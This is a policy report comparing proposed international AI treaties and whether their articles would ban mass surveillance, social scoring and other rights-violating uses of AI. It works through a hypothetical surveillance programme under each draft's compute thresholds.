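Suppose a government that has joined the agreement wants to watch its population. Its police train a new model from scratch to recognise faces on street cameras and match them with phone locations. The training run uses 5 × 10²¹ FLOP on 16 H100s in a police building. The interior ministry also runs an existing language model, DeepSeek-V3, on 2,000 chips in a declared data centre. The model reads citizens' private messages and gives each writer a loyalty score that determines whether they may hold a passport.

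The drafters' assumptions make it possible to work out how long the police need. An H100 performs 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers and about twice as many on 8-bit numbers. Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit arithmetic and chips that achieve half their maximum speed, which brings the rate back to 990 trillion:

16 chips × 9.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second ≈ 1.58 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second

5 × 10²¹ FLOP ÷ 1.58 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second ≈ 316,000 seconds, or 3.7 days

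The police could therefore finish on a long weekend, at half the computation that would require a report.

Suppose the police want a much better model and plan a run of 3 × 10²³ FLOP, 60 times as large. It would take 219 days on the same 16 chips or 11 days on 320 chips, but the 320 chips would have to be in a declared facility. The legal result depends on whether the police start from scratch or continue training a model that existed before the agreement.

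| Article | Run of 5 × 10²¹ FLOP, and scoring with an existing model | Run of 3 × 10²³ FLOP from scratch | Run of 3 × 10²³ FLOP on an existing model |
|---|---|---|---|
| I: no development of superintelligence | No breach | No breach if inspectors approve the run | Breach, because Article II presumes that the aim is superintelligence |
| IV: training | No report or approval needed | The state must report the run and obtain American and Chinese approval | Banned |
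| V: chips | The 16 chips can stay undeclared; the ministry has declared its data centre | The 320 chips must be in a declared facility | The 320 chips must be in a declared facility |
| VII: checks on chip use | Inspectors confirm that the data centre is running a finished model | Inspectors confirm that the chips carry out only the approved run | Inspectors should detect a prohibited run |
| VIII: research | No breach, if the work is specific to surveillance | No breach, if the work is specific to surveillance | No breach of this article, if the work is specific to surveillance |

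In the small case, the government does everything it wanted and still complies fully. The article on research even describes specialised applications as "permitted and encouraged" when they don't advance general capabilities, and it does not distinguish surveillance from medicine or climate modelling. An inspector who learned that the ministry was scoring private messages would have no violation to record. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights would still forbid the programme if the state had joined it, but inspectors under MIRI's draft do not enforce the Covenant.

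The ministry could also adapt its language model to the job without reporting anything. Engineers estimate the number of operations needed for training as about six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) times the number of tokens (short pieces of text) it trains on. By that estimate, 10²² FLOP would train a model with 70 billion parameters on about 24 billion tokens. If messages average 30 tokens, the ministry could train the model on nearly 800 million private messages before reaching the reporting threshold.

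The agreement could hinder the government if it chose the large run from scratch, because both inspectors must approve that run and either may refuse or demand changes. Article IV names one ground for refusal, that the Technical Body's staff have not had enough access to the data, but it does not limit the inspectors to that ground. Either the American or the Chinese inspector could therefore refuse the run because they disliked face tracking, or both could approve it without asking what the model was for. The power to refuse might protect people in some cases, but it gives them no right to protection, and it belongs to two governments that have surveillance programmes of their own.

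During an approved run, the Technical Body can order a pause if it sees "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors". The article doesn't define these, but the body's task throughout the agreement is to prevent superintelligence. A specialised model that identifies people by the way they walk is not a step towards superintelligence, though it might worry an official who cared about privacy.

If the police instead put 3 × 10²³ FLOP of further training into an old model, they break Article IV outright. Under the presumption in Article II, a police force that only wanted to read people's post would be in the same position as a laboratory trying to build a machine that could end humanity. The other parties could demand that the state hand over chips, or they could impose sanctions, and the agreement's use-of-force article might apply as a last resort. They could do none of this over the scoring programme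 next door, though it harms far more people. The Technical Body could exempt a hospital that did the same amount of further training to improve a diagnostic model, because medical technology is among the activities Article IV allows it to exempt.

The same government would face different rules under the other drafts. Miotti and Wasil's lower threshold is 10²¹ FLOP, so both police runs would fall in their regulated band, where the state must impose some safeguards of its own choosing. Running DeepSeek-V3 would be illegal for any purpose. But Miotti and Wasil count only operations on 32-bit numbers, so a developer who trained mostly in 8-bit arithmetic could argue that most of the work didn't count. MIRI's definition counts every operation, whatever format the developer used. The ministry could avoid the argument altogether by switching to a model trained on less than 10²⁴ FLOP, and continue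 scoring. Bilge's tiers would leave the small run alone and reserve the large one for the joint laboratory. Both runs are far below PauseAI's 10²⁵ FLOP.

### Why MIRI's draft is a hard case

None of the fifteen articles in MIRI's agreement restricts what a government may do to people with a permitted model, so on the articles alone this report could easily omit it. However, the material around the articles gives more attention to harmful uses of AI than the treaty text does. It names mass surveillance among the large-scale risks of advanced AI and addresses how AI is used in two other places.

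One is an appendix that describes how the world might reach the agreement in six stages. In the first, the American and Chinese heads of state issue a joint declaration promising to avoid using AI for "certain banned purposes". They also promise not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, including power grids, hospitals and election systems. In the second, states develop voluntary commitments that would, among other things, limit "escalatory or unsafe" uses of AI.

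A promise not to use AI for certain purposes is a use ban in form, but the agreement leaves the purposes blank. If it named mass surveillance as one of them and placed the promise in Article I, it would count as an inclusion. MIRI's summary of May 2026 merges the two promises into one commitment not to use AI for purposes such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, which suggests that the drafters were thinking mainly of what the two powers might do to each other. A ban on attacking a rival's election computers protects that country's voters, but it leaves both governments free to profile their own voters. The promise on infrastructure also covers only first use, so a state that was attacked could respond in kind.

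The appendix's status matters more than its wording. Scher and colleagues call the six stages a hypothetical scenario rather than a recommendation. The declaration would come before the agreement and form no part of it, and a joint declaration by two leaders would not usually be legally binding. None of the agreement's fifteen articles incorporates it, so a state that joined at the fourth stage, when the agreement takes effect, would have no duties under the declaration.

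The drafters also mention uses of AI when they discuss how the halt might end. Their main conditions are technical, such as a long record of success in alignment research, which tries to make AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend. They add that world leaders may wish to require progress on other problems first, including misuse and the concentration of power. This could be the strongest rights content in the document, because if the parties refused to permit more powerful models until governments had stopped using existing ones for repression, every state that wanted better AI would have a reason to press for reform. But it is only a suggestion in the accompanying paper. The article on duration gives the agreement no end date and sets no conditions for relaxing it.

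There is some evidence, though it is weak, for reading the gap as an exclusion. The drafters write in their introduction to the articles that they would expect different agreements to cover "different aspects" of the text, as happened with nuclear weapons. This refers to dividing up the mechanisms already in the draft, such as chip tracking and inspections, which all serve to prevent superintelligence. It does not imply that surveillance belongs in a separate treaty. The paper's reply to the charge of authoritarianism does not place ordinary surveillance outside the treaty either, because it concerns powers that the agreement itself would create.

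The agreement therefore counts as an omission, but it differs from Miotti and Wasil's treaty, which shows no sign that they had considered surveillance. MIRI's drafters knew of the harm, sketched a political promise that could have covered it, and raised the possibility of making the end of the halt depend on that promise. They then left the promise out of all fifteen articles. A reader who counted the appendix as part of the draft could reasonably call this an intended inclusion that the drafters never completed, but the classification has to follow the articles, because those are what a state would sign.

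Adding a use ban later would be possible but hard. The Technical Body can adjust thresholds and technical definitions, but a ban on scoring would be a new obligation and so would need an amendment. Amendments take effect when the Executive Council agrees by consensus, and the council begins with two members, the United States and China. Other parties may only submit recommendations, which the council need not adopt. A single council member that practised mass surveillance could therefore block a ban on it, even if a hundred other states recommended one.

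### Work published in 2026

The 2026 work on caps and halts has not filled this gap. MIRI's summary covers the same fifteen articles and lists no use ban. Finke's July paper studies when states should relax a cap. It is not a treaty draft, so this report gives it no verdict, but it bears on whether a treaty could bring in rights at the end of a halt. Finke assumes a cap like MIRI's, with the NATO countries and China as parties, and asks what should have to happen before they raise it. His most important test for any such condition is whether it reflects how far the parties have dealt with the risks that led them to impose the cap.

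The result then depends on which risks they write down. Finke's examples are harm from AI systems acting on their own, up to human extinction; military AI and the failure of deterrence; catastrophic misuse, such as an engineered pandemic; and economic problems, such as unemployment. He doesn't present the list as complete, but it omits surveillance and repression even though it includes unemployment, which kills nobody directly. An organisation that worked from these examples could raise the cap, allowing more capable models, while some of its members were using existing models to track their critics.

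## The Conditional AI Safety Treaty and other drafts that exclude rights issues by their stated scope

Neither Miotti and Wasil nor MIRI explained why their treaties ban no uses of AI. Three other proposals do state what they leave out. Their exclusions differ, and in one proposal the part of the scope statement that matters most for human rights is in a footnote.

### How the Conditional AI Safety Treaty works

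The Existential Risk Observatory first proposed its treaty in *Time* magazine in November 2024. As Otto Barten, one of the drafters, summarizes it in the post *New AI safety treaty paper out!* (2025), states would pause AI once AI safety institutes found its risks had become unacceptable. These institutes are public bodies that test advanced models, and by early 2025 the United Kingdom, the United States, Japan and several other countries had one. In the 2024 version, the trigger was loss of human control over an AI system. The Observatory expected the treaty not to affect any existing AI or future systems built for a single task, such as climate modelling.

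The fuller version of March 2025 starts with a compute threshold. Scholefield and colleagues give no figure, but let the institutes choose one, revise it and decide how to count the computation. The institutes may also add other measures of a model's power. Unlike Bilge's treaty, it has no exemption for an international laboratory.

Any developer above the threshold would face audits of its models, its security and its management. The model audits consist of evaluations, which measure what a model can do, and red-teaming, in which testers try to make it misbehave. The institutes or other public bodies would do some of this work, with access to the model's internal workings, and would repeat it during training at intervals the institutes approve. Accredited private firms could do the other audits, checking whether thieves could steal the model and whether the company has sound procedures for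 managing risk and a "safety culture". The term comes from the nuclear industry, where inspectors visit plants, read documents and interview staff about their attitudes to safety.

Cloud companies would have to identify their customers and report how much computation each one uses. States could check on one another by tracking chip sales through customs and financial records, looking for data centres by satellite, and inspecting sites. If the institutes found that a model posed an unacceptable risk, the states would have to make sure its development stopped. The treaty would need both the United States and China, and would ideally cover both civilian and military models.

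### What would count as an unacceptable risk

The paper does not define "unacceptable" risk. It lists possible sources (loss of control, other malfunctions and malicious use) and leaves the judgement to the institutes. In 2024 the Observatory had suggested keeping the risk of loss of control below about 0.002% a year, or one in 50,000, which it described as the accepted limit for nuclear reactors. The 2025 paper cites a different nuclear figure, an American goal of less than one chance in 10,000 a year that a reactor's core suffers damage. This limit is five times as high, and the paper cites it only as an example of how another industry quantifies risk. Neither figure is in the treaty's provisions.

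It is also unclear who bears the burden of proof. According to one sentence, the institutes "should be convinced" that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, which puts the burden on the developer. According to the next, states must act if the institutes determine that it does. An institute that tested a model for two months and could not tell would have grounds for a pause only under the first sentence. Such inconclusive results are likely to be common, since the British institute has warned that evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. The institutes could ask for a safety case, a structured argument from the developer that the risk stays below a set level, but the paper makes this optional.

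In practice, each institute would mostly judge its own country's companies. Scholefield and colleagues expect that only the home institute may get the access and security clearance needed for the deepest tests, so the institutes would need to accept one another's results. They don't explain what would happen if the American institute cleared a model and the Chinese side thought it dangerous. China had no official institute when they wrote, but five Chinese organisations together did similar work.

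### The scope sentence and its footnote

Scholefield and colleagues exclude "systemic risks" because the proposals they review are "not directly applicable" to such risks. This describes other people's work and doesn't imply that a treaty ought to ignore these risks, which they acknowledge are important. None of the examples they give in that sentence concerns surveillance.

The footnote gives more detail, citing pages 110 to 148 of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review of the evidence by 96 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Those pages are the report's entire section on systemic risks, and pages 139 to 143 cover privacy. The next edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), has the same three categories of risk but different headings within them.

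| Category | Headings in the 2025 edition | Headings in the 2026 edition | Place in the treaty paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | Fake content; manipulation of public opinion; cyber offence; biological and chemical attacks | AI-generated content and criminal activity; influence and manipulation; cyberattacks; biological and chemical risks | Possible ground for a pause |
| Malfunctions | Reliability; bias; loss of control | Reliability; loss of control | Possible ground for a pause |
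| Systemic risks | Labour market; global divide in AI research; market concentration; environment; privacy; copyright | Labour market; human autonomy | Excluded |

The privacy pages cover much of what a ban on mass surveillance would address. Bengio and colleagues warn that AI can identify people, track them across online platforms, and infer their race or medical conditions. They also mention that video models could watch individuals and take notes on their behaviour, and they call for research into the risk of "enhanced mass surveillance". But most of the discussion is about leaked data and malicious users. They say little there about governments and do not mention social scoring.

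Scholefield and colleagues follow the Bengio classification throughout. This supports reading the page range in their footnote as a deliberate exclusion, though a page range may seem thin evidence on its own. They describe the risks they do cover as malicious use and malfunction, with nearly the same examples, and the pause provision names those two categories and omits the third, systemic risks. They were evidently using "systemic risks" as a technical term with known contents. However, when Barten listed the systemic risks that had been out of scope, he did not name privacy or surveillance. His list included mass unemployment, extreme inequality, climate, gradual disempowerment (in which people slowly lose influence to AI), and the geopolitical risks of a superintelligence that does what its owners intend. The drafters may have excluded privacy without much thought, simply because it was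 in the chapter they excluded.

This evidence suggests that the treaty excludes surveillance and other invasions of privacy, though the documentation is weak. The treaty omits social scoring rather than excluding it, since neither the paper nor the privacy pages mention it. The privacy exclusion depends on a classification that has since changed. If the footnote were updated to cite the 2026 edition, where privacy has no heading of its own, the text would have to name privacy explicitly to exclude it.

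Barten wrote that the Observatory might address systemic risks later, "perhaps in a framework convention proposal". A framework convention would suit rights issues reasonably well, because states could add a protocol on surveillance without reopening the rules on loss of control.

### Could an institute pause a model for bias or fake content?

As worded, the Conditional AI Safety Treaty could require a pause in training because of bias or fake content. Scholefield and colleagues treat bias as a malfunction and fake content as a malicious use, and a risk from either malfunction or malicious use can justify a pause. Suppose testers at the AI safety institute find that a very large model still in training marks down job applicants with Nigerian names. If the institute called that risk unacceptable, the state would have to stop the training.

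This would be a real protection, and the drafts by MIRI and by Miotti and Wasil contain nothing similar. But it would not stop most of the practices targeted by bans on specific uses of AI. The pause applies to development, and no provision requires anyone to withdraw a finished model, so a welfare office already using a biased model to select claimants for fraud checks could continue. The pause also applies only above the compute threshold, and models below it can make sexual deepfakes.

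The nuclear comparison also fits bias poorly. A limit of one in 10,000 a year makes sense for an accident that should never happen. But language models produce some biased answers every day, so an institute that applied such a limit to bias would have to pause every model. It would need a different standard, such as a maximum gap between the scores of equally qualified applicants, and the paper does not offer one.

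The institutes may not want this work either. In February 2025 the British government renamed its institute the AI Security Institute and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Barten's post also describes the treaty as a way to reduce existential risk, "specifically loss of control", which suggests the drafters did not expect institutes to pause models over hiring decisions.

The boundary between included and excluded harms is unclear for deepfakes made without the victim's consent. Bengio and colleagues discuss these as a privacy harm but refer readers to their section on fake content for details. An institute could therefore act against them as fake content even though privacy is out of scope. It might also try to act against surveillance by classifying it as a malicious use, but since each institute would mainly examine models from its own country, it would often have to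 declare its own government's programme malicious.

### The Global AI Treaty Organisation

In *A Proposed Scheme for International Diplomacy on AI Governance* (2025), an article for the website Tech Policy Press, Judit Bayer proposes a treaty to set up a Global AI Treaty Organisation, whose purpose would be to prevent AI from causing a global catastrophe. Bayer, a legal scholar at Budapest Business School who studies technology and human rights, writes that the agreement "should not reference constitutional and human rights values".

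Bayer argues that states will not agree on policies about freedoms and jobs, because these depend on a state's ideology and on how far it puts the public ahead of companies. An AI that escaped control would threaten every state, and she compares it to an alien invasion, which might lead governments to set aside their feuds. She also believes that organisations cooperate better when they avoid discussing values, citing the IEEE, an engineers' association that writes technical standards. She concedes that even her minimal goal assumes a value judgement, that human life and civilisation are worth preserving.

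This goes further than leaving out use bans. A sentence about human rights in the preamble would contradict what Bayer has written, but not what MIRI's drafters have written.

The organisation would monitor the development of human-level AI, set basic safety requirements and respond to crises. For enforcement, Bayer proposes controlling application programming interfaces (APIs), which other software uses to send requests to a model. Companies offering powerful models through an API would sign a contract with the organisation, accept its basic ethical standards and enforce them on their customers. Those who broke the rules could lose their access keys.

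Those ethical standards might indirectly ban some uses. Bayer returned to the proposal in *Proposal for an International AI Governance Organisation to Prevent Catastrophic AI Outcomes* (2026). She notes that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have contract terms against some military and surveillance uses, and says the proposed organisation would extend this approach. If it copied the surveillance terms, a police force that tracked protesters with a commercial model could lose access to it. However, governments could veto the basic standards, so a single state that valued its surveillance programme could block such a rule. A government that ran its own model on its own computers would not need a commercial API, and Bayer acknowledges that such closed systems could escape control.

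The 2026 version is also more specific about what the organisation, now called the International AI Governance Organisation, would not cover. Its mandate "excludes divisive issues such as privacy, bias, or market regulation". Bayer warns against writing privacy or content rules into the founding charter, but she would allow branches on ethics, human rights or data governance to develop later, and groups such as the EU could agree on stricter rules among themselves. She has also moved away from the treaty form. The new version relies on a short charter and contracts with companies, and she writes that it does not call for a universal treaty.

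Bayer's proposal excludes rights issues, and the evidence for this is much stronger than it is for the Observatory's. The exclusion also covers social scoring, though she never mentions it, because an agreement that may not refer to human rights values can hardly ban social scoring for violating them.

### The civilian certification scheme

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries rather than companies. To be certified, a country would have to adopt laws that met shared minimum standards and show that it could enforce them. Certified countries would refuse to import goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell those countries advanced chips. Similarly, the American aviation regulator can already stop a country's airlines from flying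 to the United States if that country's safety oversight falls short of international standards.

The scheme covers only civilian AI, which Trager and colleagues define as everything except AI built "under the direct authority of the state" for sensitive purposes, such as military or intelligence work. They start there because private companies build most of the leading models, civilian regulation looks feasible now, and arms control is slow and often fails. They also call regulating military AI urgent and want states to pursue it in parallel. In *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, a summary of the proposal, Trager, Kreps and Harack say they expect military and intelligence systems to need a distinct regulatory approach.

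None of these reasons concerns surveillance, but under the definition, a country would keep its certificate even if its intelligence agency built a model to read every citizen's messages. The Conditional AI Safety Treaty would at least require an audit of that model if it was above the compute threshold.

It is less clear whether the scheme would cover face-recognition software that a police force bought from a company. The definition of civilian AI depends on who built the system and for what purpose, so the software would count as civilian. Elsewhere, though, Trager and colleagues distinguish civilian from "state/military" AI by its context of use, and on that test the software might fall outside the scheme once the police started using it.

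Trager and colleagues narrow the scope further for civilian systems by concentrating on threats to public safety, where they think all states have a great deal in common. They argue that societies have different values and should express them in national policies, giving the differences between the EU, the United States and China over privacy as an example. They would extend the scheme to other issues as states reached consensus.

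The standards Trager and colleagues sketch reflect that choice. States would license companies that train large models, data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips, and the development and deployment of models above the 10²⁴ FLOP threshold. Data-centre operators would have to report customers who used frontier models for "high-risk uses". This is the closest the scheme comes to a rule about use, but it requires only a report, and the paper does not list those uses.

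The proposal treats bias differently from privacy. According to the proposal, the scheme should help with harms ranging from algorithmic bias to threats to public safety, and regulators could share tests for bias without revealing the leading laboratories' technical secrets. A standard on bias could therefore come fairly early, but it would probably require developers to test their models rather than forbid employers or ministries to discriminate with them.

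The jurisdictional certification scheme excludes two subjects. Its definition of civilian AI leaves out systems that intelligence services build, and its passage on national values leaves privacy to each state, though Trager and colleagues would reopen the second exclusion if states agreed. They do not regard either subject as unimportant, since Harack's (2024) slides on the scheme, *International governance of civilian AI via jurisdictional certification*, list privacy, bias and military use among the legitimate concerns of AI governance.

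If states did reach agreement, they could add a ban on particular uses of AI to this scheme more easily than to MIRI's agreement, which would need a formal amendment. The certifying states could make a national law against social scoring a condition of the certificate. A country that kept scoring its citizens with commercial software would then risk losing its export markets for AI products, a heavier penalty than most human rights treaties impose. The country could still avoid the penalty by having its intelligence service build the scoring system.

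## Drafts that include rights provisions or reserve a place for them

Bayer and Trager and colleagues expect states to disagree about rights, so they leave most of the subject for later or for national law. In *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (2024), a discussion paper for CIGI, Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues expect some AI issues to be just as contentious but try to make room for them inside the treaty. States would negotiate and sign the convention's protocols one at a time, so that a dispute over one need not delay the others.

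### Nine potential protocols

The convention would aim for "beneficial, safe and inclusive" AI for all humanity. Cass-Beggs and colleagues list nine protocols that states might write to pursue that aim. The bans in the last column of this table are invented examples of what would fit under each heading.

| Protocol | Purpose | A use ban that would fit |
|---|---|---|
| A. Access | Give people everywhere safe AI tools and the skills to use them | None |
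| B. Global public goods | Use AI to produce things such as vaccines and green technology | None |
| C. Benefit sharing | Spread the gains from AI fairly | None |
| D. Public safety | Reduce the risks of weaponised AI and loss of control | Using AI to design a pathogen |
| E. Concentration | Prevent concentrations of power in the control of AI | Using AI to seize power |
| F. Manipulation | Reduce the risk of "super-persuasion" and protect freedom of thought | Using AI to change people's opinions covertly |
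| G. Military | Reduce global risks from military AI | Using weapons that select human targets on their own |
| H. Decisions | Make legitimate decisions about AI developments that affect everyone | None |
| I. Reflection | Hold a worldwide discussion about human-level and sentient AI | None |

Only the protocol on manipulation names a human right, freedom of thought. Article 18 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights guarantees this right, and states may not restrict it. A protocol that fully applied the right could be stricter than the AI Act's manipulation ban, which includes a test of significant harm. But Cass-Beggs and colleagues describe the protocol in a single line and do not say whether it would forbid a practice, limit how persuasive a model may be, or only ask states to study the problem.

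The protocol on concentration of power covers who controls AI. The paper's appendix mostly discusses the risk that companies and individuals who own very productive systems will use them to influence politicians. Breaking up an AI monopoly would address that risk, but it would not prevent repression by a government that uses an ordinary model to pick protesters out of a crowd.

None of the nine protocols covers surveillance or social scoring. The paper describes its list as illustrative and adds that some topics may be better handled in separate treaties, so the omission doesn't mean it rejects a protocol on these subjects. The omission is still surprising, because another part of the paper describes the danger of surveillance.

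### Hyper-surveillance and totalitarianism on the risk chart

Cass-Beggs and colleagues plot 18 risks by scope, from individuals to the whole world, and by severity, from "adaptable" to "fatal". The risks include hyper-surveillance, AI-enabled totalitarianism, privacy breaches, algorithmic bias and behavioural manipulation.

The appendix describes hyper-surveillance as a threat that cheap and effective AI poses to civil liberties, and cites a 2019 finding that at least 75 countries were using AI surveillance tools. On totalitarianism, Cass-Beggs and colleagues write that every government will have to manage the risks of greater surveillance and control, but they worry most about autocracies. They warn that, in the worst case, an oppressive regime supported by AI might be impossible to ever remove.

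The paper's discussion of risks that are both global and extreme concentrates on weaponisation and loss of control, described as particularly clear and important. Permanent tyranny is not a focus, though it is a catastrophe by most standards. A footnote mentions other global and extreme risks, including a world in which AI shapes human beliefs so thoroughly that civilisation stops developing.

The paper also mentions mass surveillance as a defence that governments might use to catch people building weapons with AI. Cass-Beggs and colleagues note that such defences could pose global risks of their own. A state that read all its citizens' messages to look for bioterrorists would be pursuing the aim of the public safety protocol, and nothing in the other eight protocols would clearly restrain it.

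### What the safety protocol would allow

Cass-Beggs and colleagues argue that states should negotiate the public safety protocol early because AI could kill millions or even billions of people, this might become possible within a few years, and all societies want to avoid it. They add that governments can work on other protocols at the same time.

One proposed obligation would forbid states to let anyone under their control develop or use a system whose risk to global public safety is "unacceptable". Although the prohibition covers use, it depends on how dangerous the system is to the world, so a lawyer who wanted to apply it to domestic surveillance would have to show that watching one country's population endangered people in others.

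The protocol would sort AI systems into four tiers of risk. Consider again the interior ministry that uses DeepSeek-V3 to score its citizens' private messages:

| Tier | Rule | Effect on the ministry |
|---|---|---|
| One: negligible risk | No common restrictions; governments regulate the system or not, as they wish | It can continue |
| Two: manageable risk | Everyone who develops or uses the system needs a licence that meets common safety standards | It needs a licence, and could probably get one by passing safety tests and guarding the model against theft |
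| Three: tolerable risk | Only a joint international laboratory may develop and run the system, to advance shared global priorities | It must stop using this model |
| Four: unacceptable risk | Nobody may develop the system until adequate controls exist | It must stop using this model |

Bilge's main rule limits only who may train the most powerful models, whereas the third tier also limits who may run them and for what purposes. A security service could not remove a tier-three model to use on its own premises. The limit on purposes is real, but it covers only the most dangerous models, which governments do not need for face recognition or scoring people.

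Rights appear among the principles suggested for the safety protocol. Restrictions on AI should do as little harm as possible to "innovation, prosperity, privacy, liberty and so on", and the parties should consider the interests and rights of future generations. The first principle would limit what the protocol itself does to people, but would not restrict a government that used a permitted system to invade their privacy. Both are suggestions for what the principles "could include", so a negotiator might drop them, and even if adopted they would only guide the parties.

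### Whether a reserved protocol is an inclusion

The convention leaves manipulation to a separate protocol, so a state that signed the convention would have no duty to stop manipulating its citizens until other states had written that protocol and it had chosen to join. One of the convention's suggested principles would commit the parties to addressing "the wide range of global challenges that AI presents", but a government could satisfy that by helping poorer countries to buy AI tools.

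Cass-Beggs and colleagues omit rights provisions from their proposed convention, but they don't exclude rights from its scope. They reserve a place for provisions on manipulation but not for any on surveillance or scoring.

The reservation does have practical value. The United States or China could veto a new ban under MIRI's agreement, but under a framework convention a group of willing states could write their own protocol on surveillance. Cass-Beggs and colleagues also expect the institutions created for the safety protocol could serve other protocols. These include a council that can apply sanctions and an adjudicator for disputes between states, so a ban on scoring might be better enforced than most human rights treaties.

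The weakness is that governments with the worst practices could decline to join. The proposal calls for the safety protocol to apply to every country eventually, because a single state could endanger the rest, but it does not call for this with the other protocols. A surveillance protocol might therefore attract mainly states that had little to change, much as many parties to the Covenant have not joined its death-penalty protocol.

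With a small addition, which Cass-Beggs and colleagues do not propose, the convention would include a rights provision rather than only reserve a place for one. It could require each party to join a protocol on surveillance within, for example, five years. Alternatively, it could limit the benefits of the joint laboratory to members of that protocol and require those members to outlaw the practice.

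### Other broad proposals

A framework convention could instead put some firm duties in its main text. *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach* (Villalobos and Maas, 2024) recommends a hybrid with a wide scope and specific obligations on issues where states already converge. The paper, which Cass-Beggs commented on, is a study of treaty design, so this report does not assess it as a draft. But its recommendation suggests that a use ban belongs in the first text states sign only if they already agree on the ban.

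The evidence of agreement on surveillance is mixed. UNESCO's recommendation against social scoring and mass surveillance is not binding, and the Council of Europe's convention requires states only to consider bans. A negotiator who applied the hybrid model strictly would probably have to start with a narrow ban, perhaps on scoring that denies people public services, and leave restrictions on wider surveillance to a protocol.

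*Global Governance of High-Risk Artificial Intelligence* (Llerena, 2023) proposes a regime with two objectives, safety and accountability. The accountability mechanisms are meant to guard against misuse that creates existential risk, though they resemble human rights law in covering transparency, oversight, complaints and enforcement. Llerena writes that the article "does not cover" the possible need to govern other risks, but hopes that the regime could complement other initiatives or give them a structure.

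Llerena sorts harms by severity rather than subject, so some surveillance might still count. The article borrows a definition of existential risk as a threat to "humanity's long-term potential", with extinction as one example. That definition would include a worldwide tyranny that nobody could overthrow, but not a city that used AI to deny housing to people with unpopular friends, or most of the practices the EU bans.

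The proposals for a United Nations convention are broader but much less complete. They come largely from The Millennium Project, a network of futures researchers led by Jerome Glenn. It began work on them by surveying experts from November to December 2023 on governing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches humans across most cognitive tasks (The Millennium Project, 2024). Some 338 people from 65 countries signed in, and they could return to read one another's comments and revise their answers.

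In a briefing sheet that June, The Millennium Project (2024) asked the General Assembly to support a group of willing states that would draft a convention with two sections, one on narrow AI and one on AGI. Narrow AI does a particular kind of task, such as recognising faces, so the first section would be an obvious place for bans on particular uses. A letter reported in Mindplex's *UN General Assembly President Requested to Convene Special Session* made the same request and suggested that the convention could lead to a specialised UN agency.

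Dividing the treaty by type of system could create a loophole. If states banned mass surveillance only in the section on narrow AI, a government might argue that it was free to use a general model for mass surveillance. The drafters would need to put the ban in both sections or in a third that applied to all AI.

Glenn's statement in the University of Turku's *Global cooperation urgently needed to govern risks of advanced AI* leaves out the convention's narrow section. In it, Glenn calls for a UN convention on AGI and an agency to enforce "rules, guardrails, auditing, and verification", but doesn't say which uses the rules would forbid. A convention limited to AGI would also not cover most of the systems that police forces use now.

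The campaign has reached the UN's margins. On 28 May 2025, an expert panel published a report on AGI for the Council of Presidents of the General Assembly, according to The Millennium Project's *High-Level AGI Expert Panel makes recommendations for the United Nations* (2025). The council consists of the assembly's former presidents, and dw2 (2025), in *Governance of the transition to AGI*, compares it to the British House of Lords. Its members can lend a proposal prestige, but they cannot adopt a treaty. In slides about AGI that June, The Millennium Project (2025) listed misuse to cause "mass harm" and systems that escape human oversight among the existential risks. Mass harm might include repression, but listing it as a risk does not prohibit it.

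Glenn was still making the case a year later, briefing the same council in May on the differences between narrow AI, AGI and superintelligence, and on the transition to AGI (Glenn 2026, *Artificial General Intelligence*). The requests to the General Assembly are for states to write a convention and contain no articles to sign, so the position on use bans remains uncertain.

The International AI Governance Alliance is at a similarly early stage. This Geneva nonprofit, an initiative of the Center for Existential Safety, wants a binding treaty that would set strict safety standards for AI research and require countries to share AI's economic benefits fairly. Neither aim would ban particular uses of AI. Its founders have described the alliance as a backup that could produce a treaty quickly after a disaster, when governments might be more willing to act. A treaty written then would probably focus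 on whatever had just gone wrong.

No full use ban appears in any of the frontier drafts whose obligations are available in enough detail to check. Only texts outside this class show what a frontier treaty with use bans might look like.

### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

*Global Call for AI Red Lines* (French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, 2025) asks governments to reach a single international agreement by the end of 2026 on what AI must never do and what people must never do with it. The two organizations launched the appeal at the UN General Assembly in September 2025. Its opening paragraph lists "systematic human rights violations" as a danger alongside engineered pandemics and mass unemployment.

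By mid-2026 the organisers offered ten examples of possible red lines, which they divide into uses and behaviours:

| Subject | Category | What the rule would forbid |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Use | Letting AI decide on a launch or other critical commands |
| Autonomous weapons | Use | Killing people with weapons that lack meaningful human control |
| Mass surveillance | Use | Using AI for social scoring and mass surveillance |
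| Impersonation | Use | Using AI that deceives people into thinking it is human |
| Children's safety | Use | Generating sexual abuse material, or manipulating minors |
| Persuasion | Use | Manipulating large populations with AI more persuasive than human experts |
| Cyberattacks | Behaviour | Releasing, without controls, AI agents that can disrupt critical infrastructure |
| Weapons of mass destruction | Behaviour | Deploying AI that helps people develop them |
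| Self-replication | Behaviour | Building AI that can copy or greatly improve itself without human permission |
| Termination | Behaviour | Building AI that people cannot shut down at once if they lose control of it |

The third example is the ban that the frontier drafts lack, and it has no compute threshold or capability test. The last two are capability limits. A government that accepted all ten would have to stop scoring its citizens and prevent any laboratory in its territory from building a system that could copy itself without permission.

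The organisers list persuasion as a use, but the rule would apply only if the model was more persuasive than human experts and somebody used it on a large population. A political party could therefore still manipulate millions of voters with a chatbot that was no more persuasive than a human expert. The EU's ban on manipulation has no such skill requirement.

The organisers say that red lines "could focus either on AI behaviors" or on uses, and define both as things too dangerous to permit under any circumstances. Their examples, which include surveillance and self-replication, are all things they think states could agree to prohibit. They don't argue that these two have a common cause or need the same inspectors. Their criterion is close to Villalobos and Maas's, and here it produces a list with both kinds of prohibition.

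The Global Call is a non-binding appeal for a treaty rather than a draft of one. The campaign endorses no specific red line and leaves the definitions to scientists and diplomats. CIVICUS's interview on the campaign, *Setting clear red lines for AI is not about stifling innovation*, also presents the examples as a guide for discussion. If a drafter copied the surveillance example into an operative article, the draft would then include a rights provision.

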